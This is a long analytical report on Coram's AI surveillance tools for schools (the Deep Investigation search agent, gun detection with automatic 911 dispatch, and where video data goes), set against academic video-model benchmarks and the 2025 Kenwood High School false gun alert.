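The principal types or speaks her question to Coram Assistant, the chat tool through which customers use Deep Investigation. When Coram launched the Assistant in January 2026, its sample questions were mostly ones that software can answer by looking up the right table, such as when Camera 57 last went offline or who had used Side Door 2 that week. Deep Investigation followed in May, and Coram hasn't described how that feature's agents divide the work.

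Intel's design shows what one round of searching looks like. A model turns the question into an embedding, a database returns the closest matches in order, another model re-ranks them, and a vision-language model writes an answer from the videos left at the top. An agent can repeat that round and change the search each time. For the principal's question, it would probably go roughly like this:

1. The agent decides what counts. It has to settle whether play-fighting is a fight, whether the car park is on campus, and on which date the past month began.
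2. It writes several searches, such as "two people punching", "student shoving another student" and "crowd gathered around someone on the ground".
3. It runs each one on the index for all 100 cameras. The recordings are spread over several appliances, so something has to send the search to each of them and merge the results.
4. A vision-language model views the best matches and throws out the hugs and the basketball games.
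5. The agent uses what it has found to search again. If three fights took place by the gym at lunchtime, it might look through every lunchtime there with a lower cutoff.
6. It stops when new searches bring up nothing new, or when it reaches a limit on time or cost.

Twelve searches with 50 results each would give 600 clips, or perhaps 200 after removing repeats. At 15 seconds each, the model would view 50 minutes of video out of 72,000 hours, or about one second per day of footage. Viewing so little video can make the search fast, but it also makes the answer depend heavily on the index.

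The software can miss events at every stage. Say 20 fights took place in view of a camera. The index represents 16 of them well enough for a search to find, the agent's searches bring up 14, and the vision-language model recognises 13. If the model mistakes no hugs for fights, every clip in the report is correct and precision is 100 percent, but recall is only 65 percent. The principal would see 13 real fights and might well conclude that the software had found them all.

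The agent also has to avoid counting the same fight twice when several cameras record it from different sides, without treating two fights in the same corridor ten minutes apart as one. In May, Coram fixed a fault that made the Assistant remove duplicate video results incorrectly. Such a fault would matter more in a count of fights than in a list of clips, because it would make the total wrong.

Some of Coram's other sample questions need a different approach. One is how long a conveyor ran without product. The clips that best match "empty conveyor" won't give a duration, so the software has to check the belt at regular intervals. This is quite feasible, since checking one camera every ten seconds over an eight-hour shift takes only 2,880 frames. Another is how many customers sampled a product and left without buying. The agent would have to follow each person from the sample table to the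 tills and the exit, and confirm that they never paid. I expect it to do much better on the conveyor question.

In July, Coram added a Stop button to the Assistant, which also halts any Deep Investigation work behind the answer. One reason Coram gives for stopping is that the software has misinterpreted the question. The feature is sensible, but the principal can only use it for this if she can tell how the software interpreted her question. If the agent leaves out the car park without telling her, she has no reason to press Stop.

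### Adding the doors and visitors

Coram hasn't explained how Deep Investigation matches video with door records, but it has described a simpler kind of matching, which it introduced for visitors in July. If a school photographs visitors at check-in, staff can click a search button beside the photo. The software finds the detection closest to the check-in time and traces that person across the cameras for the ten minutes before and after.

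This procedure is fixed and involves no planning, but an agent would need the same information: a time, a place, and a face or set of clothes. In the tablet case, the contractor signed in at 3:10. The button would show where he went between 3:00 and 3:20, but finding anything he did later that afternoon would take further searching.

Door records could also help with some fights. If the report places a fight outside the gym at 12:07, the door log may show which badges opened the nearby doors just before. The match depends on the camera and door system clocks agreeing. Since July, the Assistant has displayed detections and door events in the camera's local time zone, which prevents confusion for an organisation with sites in several states but doesn't correct a clock that runs fast. A customer who buys both camera software and door controllers from Coram may have less trouble with mismatched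 clocks than one who connects an older door system, though Coram gives no figures for either setup.

The software needs more than footage to identify someone by name. One of Coram's sample questions for the Assistant asks which locations "Superintendent Oliver" visited this week. To answer from video, the software needs a stored picture of Oliver's face, which it can use only where the law allows face recognition. It can also answer from the door log using only Oliver's badge records, but the answer will be wrong if Oliver lent the badge to somebody.

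### What comes back

According to Coram's notes for August 2026, Deep Investigation's results now "consistently arrive as a structured report", which suggests that they sometimes didn't before. The Assistant also now numbers its results so that a reference in the answer matches a clip on the screen. The principal can read that a fight took place outside the gym at 12:07, then open the clip to check.

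The numbered clips are the best safeguard Coram describes, but they can't show that the list is complete. To show that, the report would also need to list the searches the agent ran, the cameras and hours it covered, and perhaps the clips it nearly included. Some of this should be easy to add, because Coram's software already tracks which cameras are offline. A line reading "camera 12, by the bus stop, was offline from the 4th to the 11th" would give the principal more information than another paragraph of summary. Coram doesn't say whether its reports include this kind of information.

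To blur students' faces, software has to find every face in every frame and follow it as the students move. Thirteen 15-second clips at 15 frames a second contain 2,925 frames. If the blurring failed in 1 percent of them, about 29 frames would show a student's face, and a parent could recognise a child from just one. Fights are also hard to blur well because people turn quickly and block each other from view.

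In May, Coram displayed options for motion, audio and watermark beside each video download, but none for blurring. A school that needs blurring should ask for a demonstration on a clip of a crowded corridor and check the result frame by frame before showing it to anyone.

### Gun detection takes a different route

The gun detector doesn't wait for a question, and it has only seconds to reach a decision.

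According to *Omnilert vs ZeroEyes vs Coram* (Waters, 2026), Coram Point analyses each frame on site, looking for a visible handgun or long rifle in someone's hands. If it finds one, it sends "event data" to the cloud, where several more AI models check the detection. Coram sends an alert only if they confirm it.

Coram changed both halves of this process in 2026. Until May, a single frame could trigger an alert. Now the software checks several frames first, because objects that briefly look like a gun were one of the most common causes of unnecessary alerts. The extra delay should be small, since five frames at 15 frames a second take a third of a second. But a gun visible in only one frame, as someone turns or passes a doorway, may no longer trigger an alert. In August, Coram rebuilt the check around a stronger model, which the company says catches more real guns, raises fewer false alarms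 and confirms detections about 30 percent faster. Coram published no error rates with either change.

Coram's *Add AI gun detection to your existing cameras* promises an alert in under 5 seconds, while its *Life-Saving Weapon Detection* promises one in under 10. The difference hardly matters to a teacher deciding whether to lock a classroom door. It would be more useful to know how often Coram meets either target on an ordinary school's internet connection.

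If the school also has Coram's emergency product, a lockdown and a 911 call with live video can follow.

#### A check by software or a check by people

Like VOLT AI, ZeroEyes, a competitor that sells only gun detection, uses human verification, with trained staff in a centre that operates around the clock. This account comes from Waters, writing on Coram's website, but it is favourable enough to ZeroEyes to be believable, since Waters recommends the company to buyers with very little tolerance for false alarms. Under "Human Verification" in the comparison table, Coram's entry is its cloud check, which involves no human.

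Using several models can filter out many errors if the models make different ones. Suppose the appliance sends 1,000 harmless objects to the cloud, where three models each wrongly accept 10 percent of them. If an object gets through only when all three agree, about one will get through if their mistakes are unrelated, compared with 100 if they all make the same mistakes. The real number is probably in between, because models trained on similar pictures will tend to misidentify the same realistic toy.

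A stricter check also misses more real guns. If three models each confirm 95 percent of real guns and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will confirm only about 86 percent. Coram hasn't published how many models it uses or whether they must all agree.

People are better than software at using context. Someone who sees thirty teenagers in matching uniforms spinning rifles will guess it's a colour guard rehearsal. But people are slower, and a good replica can fool them too. They also have to be paid around the clock, and Waters points out that ZeroEyes depends on its review centre keeping up as it adds customers.

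The alert goes to the school's own staff, who can watch the clip and confirm it. How much this protects against a false alarm depends on Automatic Dispatch, a feature Coram introduced in June that schools can switch on separately for each type of emergency. For most types, a partner company contacts the school to verify the emergency before notifying 911. Emergencies that start with a gun alert "skip the verification step", according to Coram's June notes, and go straight to 911.

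Coram presents this as a safety measure, and the time saved could matter a lot if the gun is real. But if it's a theatre prop, armed police are on their way to a school and the dispatch partner hasn't checked with anyone there. Coram doesn't make clear whether a staff member must confirm the alert first. It says on its gun-detection page that staff can see what is happening before they decide what to do, but also that lockdowns and 911 dispatch can start "the moment a detection is confirmed", which could mean confirmed by a person or by the cloud models. A school should get an answer in writing before it turns the feature on.

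It should also find out how to cancel a police dispatch. According to Coram's list of June fixes, closing an emergency in the app no longer does this. The change is sensible, since someone might close an emergency by accident or under threat, but a deputy head who closes a false alarm may wrongly think she has stopped the police from coming.

Coram says on its sales pages that its check will "eliminate false alarms". In June it added a way for outside software to send a thumbs-down on a gun alert, to help tune the detector. It also started warning customers who turn on optional handgun stances that doing so changes the detector's sensitivity. Both features are reasonable, since every detector makes mistakes.

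### What leaves the building

Coram says on its search page that "your video never leaves the building" and that it never sends video to an external LLM (a large language model run by another company). Coram's other documents show that the first claim is false if taken literally.

| Task | In the building | Outside it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous recording | Coram Point stores the video | Clips that users save to the cloud | Documented |
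| Detecting people, vehicles and plates | Coram Point | Users view the results through the cloud | Documented |
| Plain-language search | Coram Point | At least the question and the results, in the web app | Partly inferred |
| Deep Investigation | Coram Point, according to Coram | Probably some of the planning, and the saved chats | Mostly inferred |
| Gun detection | Coram Point makes the first detection | Other models confirm it, and Coram sends the alert | Documented |
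| Emergency response | Door locks | Clips to staff, live video to responders | Documented |

The gun check is the clearest case of footage leaving the building. Waters's phrase "event data" is vague, but vision models need some kind of picture to confirm a gun, so at least a few frames must leave before anyone has decided that there is one. Those frames may show students who were carrying umbrellas, not guns. Saved clips also leave the building. Coram advertises cloud storage for important clips as a benefit because they survive after the recorder erases its own copy.

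It would be fairer to say that the continuous recordings stay on site, while selected clips and frames leave the site when a feature needs them. That is still an advantage over a system that uploads everything.

It is less clear where Deep Investigation runs. After describing the agents on its search page, Coram says that "it all runs on an appliance on your own network", which is hard to believe in full given the hardware. The 16-camera version of Coram Point has up to 8 gigabytes of graphics memory. An AI model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, would fill all of that at one byte per parameter, leaving no room for the detectors that process video from 16 cameras. Engineers can compress models further or use smaller ones, so the appliance could plausibly search an index and view clips, but planning an investigation and writing a good report usually require a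 larger model.

The agent also answers questions about several sites at once. An appliance in one school can't access another school's recordings unless something connects the two, and users can start a conversation on a computer and continue it on a phone. The simplest arrangement would be for each appliance to search its own video while a model in Coram's cloud directs the searches and writes the report. If Coram runs that model itself, it could still truthfully say that no video goes to an external LLM. But the text alone can be sensitive, because a line like "Boy in red hoodie punches smaller boy outside gym, 12:07" is a record about two children.

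Waters also says that when the internet connection drops, the appliance keeps recording, but viewing, search and cloud alerts stop until the connection returns. Apparently, even a technician on site couldn't search the video, although the appliance holds both the footage and the search software. The appliance might detect a gun during an outage, but checking the detection and sending the alert both depend on the cloud, so a school should keep a way to raise the alarm without the internet.

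Customers can also send data outside Coram's system themselves. Since January, Coram has offered an API that lets other software retrieve a customer's data, and since August that software has been able to download the video clip behind an alert. If a school used the API to let ChatGPT or Claude read its alerts and clips, the video would go to an outside company's model. Coram's promise about its own search would not cover that, so the school would need to check the other company's terms.

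*Coram AI review 2026* (Lee, 2026), written for the camera software company Spot AI, gave Coram 2.5 out of 5 for clarity about storage, on the grounds that Coram doesn't publish where full-resolution video is kept. However, Coram states on both its help pages and its product page that this video is kept on Coram Point. Lee discloses that Spot AI competes with Coram, and the review marks Coram down in areas that Spot AI advertises as strengths. Lee's advice that buyers get the retention terms in writing is sounder, since the number of days of storage in a licence doesn't determine what happens to saved clips or the index after the contract ends.

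Without Coram's help, a customer could get a good idea of whether Deep Investigation sends full clips, still frames or written descriptions out of the building. Its network engineer could ask the agent a question on a quiet evening, leave the clips in the answer unopened, and measure how much data the appliance sends out. Two hundred full clips would come to about 1.5 gigabytes, and a few still frames from each would probably come to tens of megabytes. Written descriptions of the same clips would take up well under one megabyte.

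## Controlled tests of AI that searches and interprets video

Nobody outside Coram appears to have tested its software and published the results. Lee's *Coram AI review* gives the product 3.3 out of 5 overall, but bases every score on material that Coram publishes. On its weapon detection page, Coram says that dozens of law enforcement agencies have vetted the detector "for their own communities". This vetting could have been anything from a month of staged trials to a demonstration.

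In 2023 IPVM, a trade publication about security cameras, tested commercial face recognition systems at different camera angles and in different light. It found significant differences between the performance vendors claimed and the accuracy it measured, according to Biometric Update's *IPVM launches evaluation of facial recognition systems in real-world conditions*.

The closest evidence on how well an AI investigator would work comes from academic benchmarks, in which researchers test models on a fixed set of videos and questions and count the correct answers. The results below don't cover Coram or any named competitor, but they show which parts of the job are hard for this kind of software in general.

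### Finding a moment in a long video

*NexSight* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of 310 questions about 108 videos totaling 74 hours. Typical questions ask which of two events far apart in a video came first, or exactly when something changed. The AI agent gets a rough overview of a video, chooses which stretches to watch closely, and can zoom in on a single frame.

The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered 169 of the 310 questions correctly (54.5 percent) when it could search the videos. It answered 135 correctly when it could not search and was instead shown 128 frames spread evenly over each video, and 246 when the researchers gave it the relevant evidence. So about 77 questions seem to depend on finding the right moment, which a better index would help with. It would not help with the other 64, which the model got wrong even when given the evidence.

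Search tools don't help every model. One with 35 billion parameters scored 28 percent when it could search and 33 percent when it received 64 frames instead. Xie and colleagues then trained a related model on fewer than 6,000 examples, including records of other models searching for answers, and its score with search rose from 21 to 42 percent. Two products that both advertise an "agent" could therefore differ a lot in how well they search.

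Scores are higher on LVBench, an older test. *Caption-once, Frames-on-Demand* (2026) describes it as 1,549 questions about 103 YouTube videos averaging 68 minutes. *Deep Video Discovery* (2025) was an early agent for such videos. It could browse a whole video, search for clips or inspect single frames. Its developers reported the best results at the time, but it needed more computation. *VideoTapestry* (2026) lists another agent, Active Video Perception, at 74.8 percent on LVBench. Small differences between such scores may mean little because grading errors can change them. Five days after releasing Deep Video Discovery, its developers corrected grading code that had mishandled answers in brackets, and its reported accuracy rose.

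These tests are much smaller than the job Coram advertises. LVBench contains 117 hours of video, which a school with 100 cameras records in about 70 minutes. The questions also come with the right video already chosen, whereas an agent looking for last month's fights at that school has to decide where to look in 72,000 hours of footage.

Another experiment suggests how much the index matters. For *ForeSea*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,041 multiple-choice questions about clips from UCF-Crime, a public collection of surveillance videos of real crimes. In one version of the test, the model saw only written captions of the clips. It got 52 percent of the questions right with captions written by another copy of the model, and 83 percent with the reference captions that came with the clips. The comparison favors the reference captions, because the researchers had used them to write the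 questions. Still, a model that answers only from captions can't recover what they left out.

### Fights, thefts and falls

Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues (2026), in *VESSI*, tested four vision-language models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on the 950 crime videos in UCF-Crime. The videos fall into 13 categories, including fighting, shoplifting and stealing. The researchers took one frame a second and asked the models a yes-or-no question about it, such as "Do you see an act of fighting in the frame?" They labelled 5,909 frames by hand, from all 13 categories, and compared the models' answers with these labels. As a control, they asked the models the same questions about 50 videos with no crime in them.

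| Model | Frames flagged that show the crime | Other frames flagged in crime videos | Frames flagged in ordinary videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 25% | 6% | 0.07% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 41% | 18% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 78% | 55% | 17% |
| InstructBLIP | 95% | 82% | 42% |

InstructBLIP finds nearly every crime because it answers yes almost every time. Qwen2.5-VL misses three quarters of the frames that show a crime, but this is less serious than it sounds because one flagged frame is enough to lead a person to the right place, and a 30-second fight gives the model 30 chances to flag one. It flagged at least one frame in 87 percent of fighting videos, 75 percent of stealing videos and 71 percent of shoplifting videos, though some of those flags may have been on the wrong frames.

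Qwen2.5-VL's false alarm rate of 0.07 percent would produce about 181,000 wrong flags a month at a school with 100 cameras, which would record 259 million frames at one a second. If 20 fights took place that month and each lasted half a minute, the model would correctly flag about 150 frames. On the hand-labelled frames, 72 percent of its flags were correct, but fewer than one in a thousand would be at the school because fights are much rarer there. An investigator can avoid some of these false alarms by ranking the results and showing only the top few dozen, but real fights could then be left out if enough of the many lookalikes rank above them.

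Cavasin and colleagues also report that Qwen2.5-VL cut review time by more than 85 percent. The figure compares the computer's processing time, an average of 23 minutes for each category of crime, with the 156 minutes it would take to play the videos. It leaves out the time a person needs to check what the model flagged. A buyer who hears that AI turns hours of work into minutes should ask whether the vendor's figure includes that time.

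Models do better on whole clips than on single frames. Benschop, Meo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video*, gave four small models clips from RWF-2000, a set of real videos labelled as either fighting or normal. Accuracy was between 82 and 86 percent. The paper's accuracy measure gives the two classes equal weight, so the share of fights each model caught follows from its accuracy and its false-positive rate:

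fights caught = 2 × accuracy − share of normal clips correctly left alone

Gemma-3 caught 93 percent of the fights (2 × 86.25 − 79.5) but had false alarms on 20.5 percent of normal clips. VideoLLaMA-3 caught 75 percent of the fights, with false alarms on 8.5 percent of normal clips. Benschop and colleagues conclude that such models show promise for simple tasks like spotting fights but aren't reliable enough for complex surveillance without human supervision.

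Blurring the faces in the clips lowered accuracy by 2 to 5 percentage points and raised false alarms by 2 to 10.5 points, even though a fight mostly involves arms and bodies. A school that wants blurred clips should therefore have the software search the footage before blurring it.

The two studies tested seven models in total, all small and some several years old. A current frontier model would probably do much better. But Coram's 16-camera appliance has room only for a small model, so the results may be closer to what the appliance can do on site than to what a model in the cloud can do.

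A care home or warehouse can't use UCF-Crime or RWF-2000 to judge Coram's slip-and-fall detector, because UCF-Crime has no category for falls and RWF-2000 contains only fights and normal scenes.

### Explaining a crime away, or calling the police

Sometimes a model sees an event but describes it wrongly. *Chain-of-Anomaly Thoughts with Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports a "strong normality bias" in surveillance footage. When asked directly whether something is wrong, models often fail to recognise a crime and instead describe the scene in softer terms. The paper attributes this partly to training data, which contains far more safe, ordinary scenes than criminal ones. In a school, a model could describe an assault as "students interacting near the lockers", and a search for fights wouldn't find that description.

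An earlier experiment found errors in the other direction. *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (Jain, Calacci and Wilson, 2024) tested models on videos from home security cameras, asking whether a crime was taking place and whether to call the police. (This is a different Jain from Coram's chief executive.) Gemini and Claude recommended calling the police in around 40 percent of the videos that showed no crime. A model could also contradict itself by recommending a call to the police for a video in which it had reported no crime.

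The researchers didn't ask people the same questions, though they thought residents were unlikely to call the police that often. The models are long out of date, so the 40 percent figure shouldn't be applied to a current product. Repeating the experiment would cost little. The two findings don't really conflict, because describing a scene and giving advice are different tasks, and a model can be too lax in describing and too cautious in advising. A deputy head who uses an AI investigator would do well to ask it what happened and decide for herself how to respond.

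### One person, several cameras

In the case of the missing tablets, the agent has to find the contractor on the entrance camera and recognise him again in the corridor. Park and colleagues tested part of this task. For some questions, they supplied a cropped picture of a person and asked, for example, when that person joined a fight. Their system tracks everyone in the video, makes an embedding of each track, and passes the three best matches to a video model. On questions that required finding a person, it got 60.5 percent right from a picture and 72 percent from a written description. The video model alone, working from the whole clip, got 49.5 percent right from a picture.

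Each question concerned a single clip, and the clips averaged six minutes. Park and colleagues have in mind investigators who search footage from many cameras over hours or days, but their test doesn't include moving from one camera to the next.

*CrossView* (Shah, Sharan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on video from several cameras at once. Its surveillance questions come from MEVA, a set of recordings of a wide outdoor area with many overlapping views. The models had to count people across cameras, put events in order, or identify which camera had the most persistent view of an activity. GPT-5.2 scored between 22 and 35 percent on the five kinds of multiple-choice question, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options.

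These scores probably understate what current AI can do. GPT-5.2 answered each question from 16 frames per camera, spread evenly over the recording, with no way to get more, and much stronger models have since replaced it. Qwen2.5-7B, a small and older model, scored a surprising 83 percent on putting MEVA events in order, while GPT-5.2 scored 22 percent and the newer Qwen3-8B scored 37 percent. Yet Qwen2.5-7B scored only 24 percent on the same task with driving videos. A quirk in the questions seems more likely to explain its high score than a special ability to interpret surveillance footage.

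Shah and colleagues' questions may well have flaws, because software generated them from labels on the videos, GPT-5.2 put them into words, and no person checked them. When Park and colleagues had people review the machine-written questions for their own test, the reviewers rejected half. Shah and colleagues used a more structured method, so their share of bad questions could be lower. Both papers compare models only with one another. Testing people on the same questions would help show whether low scores come from weak models or bad questions.

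*A Skill-augmented Agentic Framework and Benchmark for Multi-Video Understanding* (2026) has 11 multiple-choice tasks, including matching identities across videos. Matching is easier in this format than it would be for an agent in a school, because the answer choices narrow the possibilities to a few. In the school, the contractor could be any of several hundred people, or may never have entered the corridor.

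### Counting and timing

Many of the questions Coram suggests for its agent require counting. To report that there were exactly three fights, the agent has to make sure it hasn't missed a fourth or counted one twice.

Xie and colleagues found that better searching alone doesn't solve this. When a model chose which stretches of video to watch, it saw 41 percent of the relevant moments, compared with 20 percent when it watched fixed stretches with the same number of frames. But it failed to combine those moments, and its counts across separate stretches didn't improve. Their specially trained model gained 37.5 percentage points on these counts, so developers can reduce this weakness.

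Park and colleagues saw similar trouble in surveillance clips. In their counting example, which they call the hardest, both their system and a standard video model undercounted the occurrences.

Timing was measured by overlap, which is the number of seconds covered by both the software's answer and the actual event, divided by the number covered by either. Suppose a fight lasts from 12:07:00 to 12:07:30, and the software puts it between 12:07:20 and 12:08:20. The two share 10 seconds out of 80, or 12.5 percent. The main version of the system averaged 13.6 percent, and the best variant averaged 18.4 percent. Such averages could come from answers that are all slightly off or from a mixture of good answers and complete misses.

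This hardly matters to someone who only wants to see the fight, because she can rewind the clip, but it matters a great deal for measuring how long the conveyor ran without product. In the example above, the software reported the event as twice its actual length, and an operations manager who read only the total would have no reason to doubt it.

### Asking the same question twice

A single benchmark score doesn't show whether a model would give the same answer tomorrow. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humanity's First Exam* with 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped into families of four close variants. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them.

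The top five models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, the average fell to 85.8 percent. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. More reasoning time helped much less with pictures than with text.

The questions use text and still images, not video, and the researchers kept only those that at least one model had failed in an early trial. So the scores probably understate how reliable the models are on everyday pictures. But an error becomes more likely when a task has many steps. If an investigation depends on 12 visual judgments, each with a 97 percent chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the chance that all 12 are right is about 69 percent (0.97^12).

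Users can use this inconsistency to their advantage. If a principal asks for last month's fights three times, in different words, and gets three different lists, she knows that none of them is complete. Combining the lists will probably give her more of the real fights, but also more wrong clips to discard. Three identical lists are weaker evidence that nothing is missing, because all three searches use the same index and would miss anything it lacks.

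### Twenty fights

These errors can distort even a report that looks well supported. Suppose 20 fights took place in view of a camera last month, and the software has a recall of 80 percent and a precision of 70 percent. These figures are invented but not unreasonable given the tests above. The software would find 16 of the fights and miss 4. Its report would contain about 23 clips, of which about 7 would be wrong.

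The principal wants to know where to post an extra supervisor. Errors are rarely spread evenly. Suppose most of the wrong clips show wrestling practice in the gym, and all four missed fights happened in a dimly lit car park.

| Place | Real fights | Clips in the report | Left after a person checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Canteen | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Car park | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 20 | 23 | 16 |

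The car park is the worst place in the school for fights, but the report shows the fewest there and more than half in the gym.

The principal can watch all 23 clips in about six minutes if each lasts 15 seconds. She will recognise the wrestlers and delete the wrong clips, which raises the precision to 100 percent. The gym then no longer stands out, but the car park still comes last because she can't check clips that the search didn't return.

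Some systems automate the check. *OmniEye* (Keita, Srbinovska and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that searches police body-camera footage from Rochester, New York. A model first describes every 30-second stretch of video, and the agent searches those descriptions. Before the agent can cite a stretch, it has to run the model on it again, this time with the question included. The software deletes any citation that skipped this step. Coram could sensibly adopt a similar rule, but it mainly removes false finds. If the first description left out a fight, the agent may never look at that stretch again. The agent can also recheck only six stretches per question, so it couldn't confirm all 16 fights in one answer.

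Watching random footage is very unlikely to reveal any of the four misses. Someone who watched 100 of the month's 72,000 hours would have about a 1 in 180 chance of seeing one.

The school's own records are more useful. Suppose teachers reported 10 fights that month and the software found 8 of them. If it found the same share of the unreported fights, the 16 confirmed fights are about 80 percent of the total, so the total is about 20. This estimate will be too low if the software and the teachers tend to miss the same fights, which is quite likely in a dark car park. Even so, the check takes an hour or less and gives the principal an estimate of recall, which no vendor has offered her.

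### Test videos and a real building

LVBench's videos include sport, television shows and cartoons. They were shot to show the action, and in many cases an editor cut out the dull parts. A camera on a corridor ceiling records unedited footage of the tops of people's heads. Xie and colleagues also used a general collection of long videos, so their scores are better evidence of how well AI searches video than of how well it interprets surveillance footage.

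UCF-Crime is much closer to a real security archive, but its crime videos average about two minutes, and each was included because it shows a crime. Keita and colleagues' sample from a working archive was very different. Their model classified 67 percent of the 30-second segments from 993 police recordings as "boring" and only 3.5 percent as footage that someone must watch. Police officers go where there is trouble, so the share that someone must watch would surely be far lower in a school corridor. UCF-Crime has also been public since 2018, so some models may have been trained on its clips, which would make their scores too high.

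An average score also hides differences between cameras. When Cavasin and colleagues examined cases where their models' output differed from their own labels, they found people partly hidden from view, events just outside the picture, and frozen frames. Each building has its own mix of these problems. Software with 80 percent recall overall might find nearly every fight in a brightly lit canteen and half of those in a car park, as in the example. A school can't learn from a public benchmark which of its cameras will give poor results.

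The scores could be too low in one respect, because the tests above give a model video, sometimes with sound, but no door log or visitor list. In the tablet theft, the door log points the agent to the right moments. Xie and colleagues did something similar when they gave GPT-5.6 Sol the evidence, and its score rose from 54.5 to 79.4 percent. An agent with good door records might therefore do considerably better on thefts from locked rooms than on fights in a car park, where there are no such records.

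## Gun detection in schools: the record from real deployments

A false gun alert from Coram's software can bring armed police to a school within minutes. Gun detection has a longer public record than AI investigators do, because Coram's competitors have run detectors on school cameras for years and some of their errors have made the news.

The record of gun detection in schools consists of incidents, company statements and one official investigation. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* reports that there appear to be no independent, peer-reviewed studies of how well commercial AI weapons detection works in schools or anywhere else. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told Undark that the algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint but "we don't know yet how successful or valid" they are in the real world.

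None of the incidents below involved Coram, but this is only weak evidence in its favour. Undark names Omnilert, VOLT AI and ZeroEyes as the main suppliers, and a company with fewer schools would have fewer incidents even if its detector were worse. Schools also have little reason to publicise a false alert that staff cancel. In Coram's customer story from Coral Academy, the system flagged a police officer's gun, so the alert doesn't show how it handles a threat.

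### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, four football players were outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, eating Doritos and waiting for a ride home. The county's schools use software from Omnilert, a Virginia company, to look for guns in video from their existing cameras. The times below are from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

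| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police department liaison review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

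*School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) describes the police response as the students recounted it in a later lawsuit. At least six police cars pulled up and eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn. The officers ordered all four boys to their knees, handcuffed them, and searched them and their backpacks, but found no weapon. "It's the Omnilert," one officer said. Another thanked the boys for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem."

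### The detector's error

Maryland's Inspector General for Education reported on the incident in November 2025. According to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, investigators concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand rather than to the bag. Taki Allen, who was 16, was holding something near his hip that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. An Omnilert spokesperson instead said that the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image made it look like a gun. A better camera might help with poor lighting, but if the software reacted to the hand, a student holding a phone the same way could set off another alert even in perfect light.

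Omnilert's monitoring team also got it wrong. The team reviewed the image before the district did and saw "what appeared to be a firearm", company spokesman Blake Mitchell told The Banner. Allen said the picture an officer showed him looked like a bag of chips.

According to the students, the software had put the probability of a gun at 90 percent. A detector's score usually measures how closely an image resembles the guns in its training data. It can't be read as the chance that a real gun is present unless someone has checked it against results from the same cameras. Baltimore County staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and the inspector general found that fewer than 1 percent required a call to the police. Unless most of the other alerts had far lower scores, far fewer than nine in ten alerts scored at 90 percent can have involved real danger.

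### After the cancellation

The district's staff had corrected the error by 7:06. All the harm to the students came later and resulted from how people passed on information.

Fifteen people received the Kenwood notification, five in the school system and ten in the police department. Under the district's procedure, safety staff in the central office decide whether to call the police, and principals get the messages only to keep them informed. But a principal who gets a text with a picture of a possible gunman at their school is likely to feel they should act.

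The principal opened the alert on a phone, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. Investigators noted that anyone zooming in on the student's hand could easily miss the cancellation, which arrived as a separate text. The principal told them she had tried to contact safety staff and noticed the cancellation only after police told her they had cleared the grounds. Because it was after school hours, the resource officer passed the report to the precinct, so the warning went through two more people without either stopping it.

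A better detector would have prevented all this by not sending the alert. A cancellation that replaced the original picture on the principal's screen would also have prevented it, as would a dispatcher who checked whether the alert was still active. These last two fixes are cheaper and more dependable, because any detector will still make some mistakes.

SecurityInfoWatch's *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* offers some support for this. A security official in a neighbouring district that runs the same system said it had recorded no false alarm as severe as Kenwood's, and credited sending alerts to trained security staff instead of principals. This is one official's account of his own programme, and such severe incidents are rare enough that luck could explain the difference. But because both districts use the same software, the comparison at least suggests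 that procedure matters.

Coram's customers face a similar risk because each school chooses who receives its gun alerts, and closing an emergency in the app no longer cancels a police dispatch. A school could rehearse this by staging an alert that one person cancels while another, who hasn't been told, tries to call for help.

### "Worked as intended"

The district and Omnilert both said at first that the technology had worked as intended. That is defensible for the detector if it was meant to flag anything that might be a gun and let people reject the false alarms. It is a poor description of the whole system, which also includes Omnilert's reviewers and the text messages.

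The district later said the inspector general's report affirmed the district's own review, and agreed to adopt its recommendations. The report recommended reconsidering how many people receive alerts, using the Omnilert app instead of texts so that everyone sees the same thing, and training executive staff and police twice a year. Investigators were told that administrators had been trained in person before the system went live, but couldn't confirm it because the district provided no attendance logs.

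Julian Jones, the county councilman who asked for a review, said both agencies had shown him examples in which Omnilert "captured valuable information that helped prevent bad outcomes". The district's update includes none of these examples. Even two or three, with names removed, would have been useful evidence for the software.

The inspector general also found that Omnilert "did not show any bias", reasoning that it looks at a moving object and takes no account of race or gender. But a detector that ignores race can still make more errors about dark hands against dark clothing if its training pictures included few of them. Comparing false alerts across groups of students would show whether Omnilert has this problem, and thousands of past alerts would probably be enough if the district kept the images. Allen and the three friends with him are Black. His grandfather, Lamont Davis, also raised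 a question that no test of the software can answer, whether the principal would have alerted anyone if the boys had been white.

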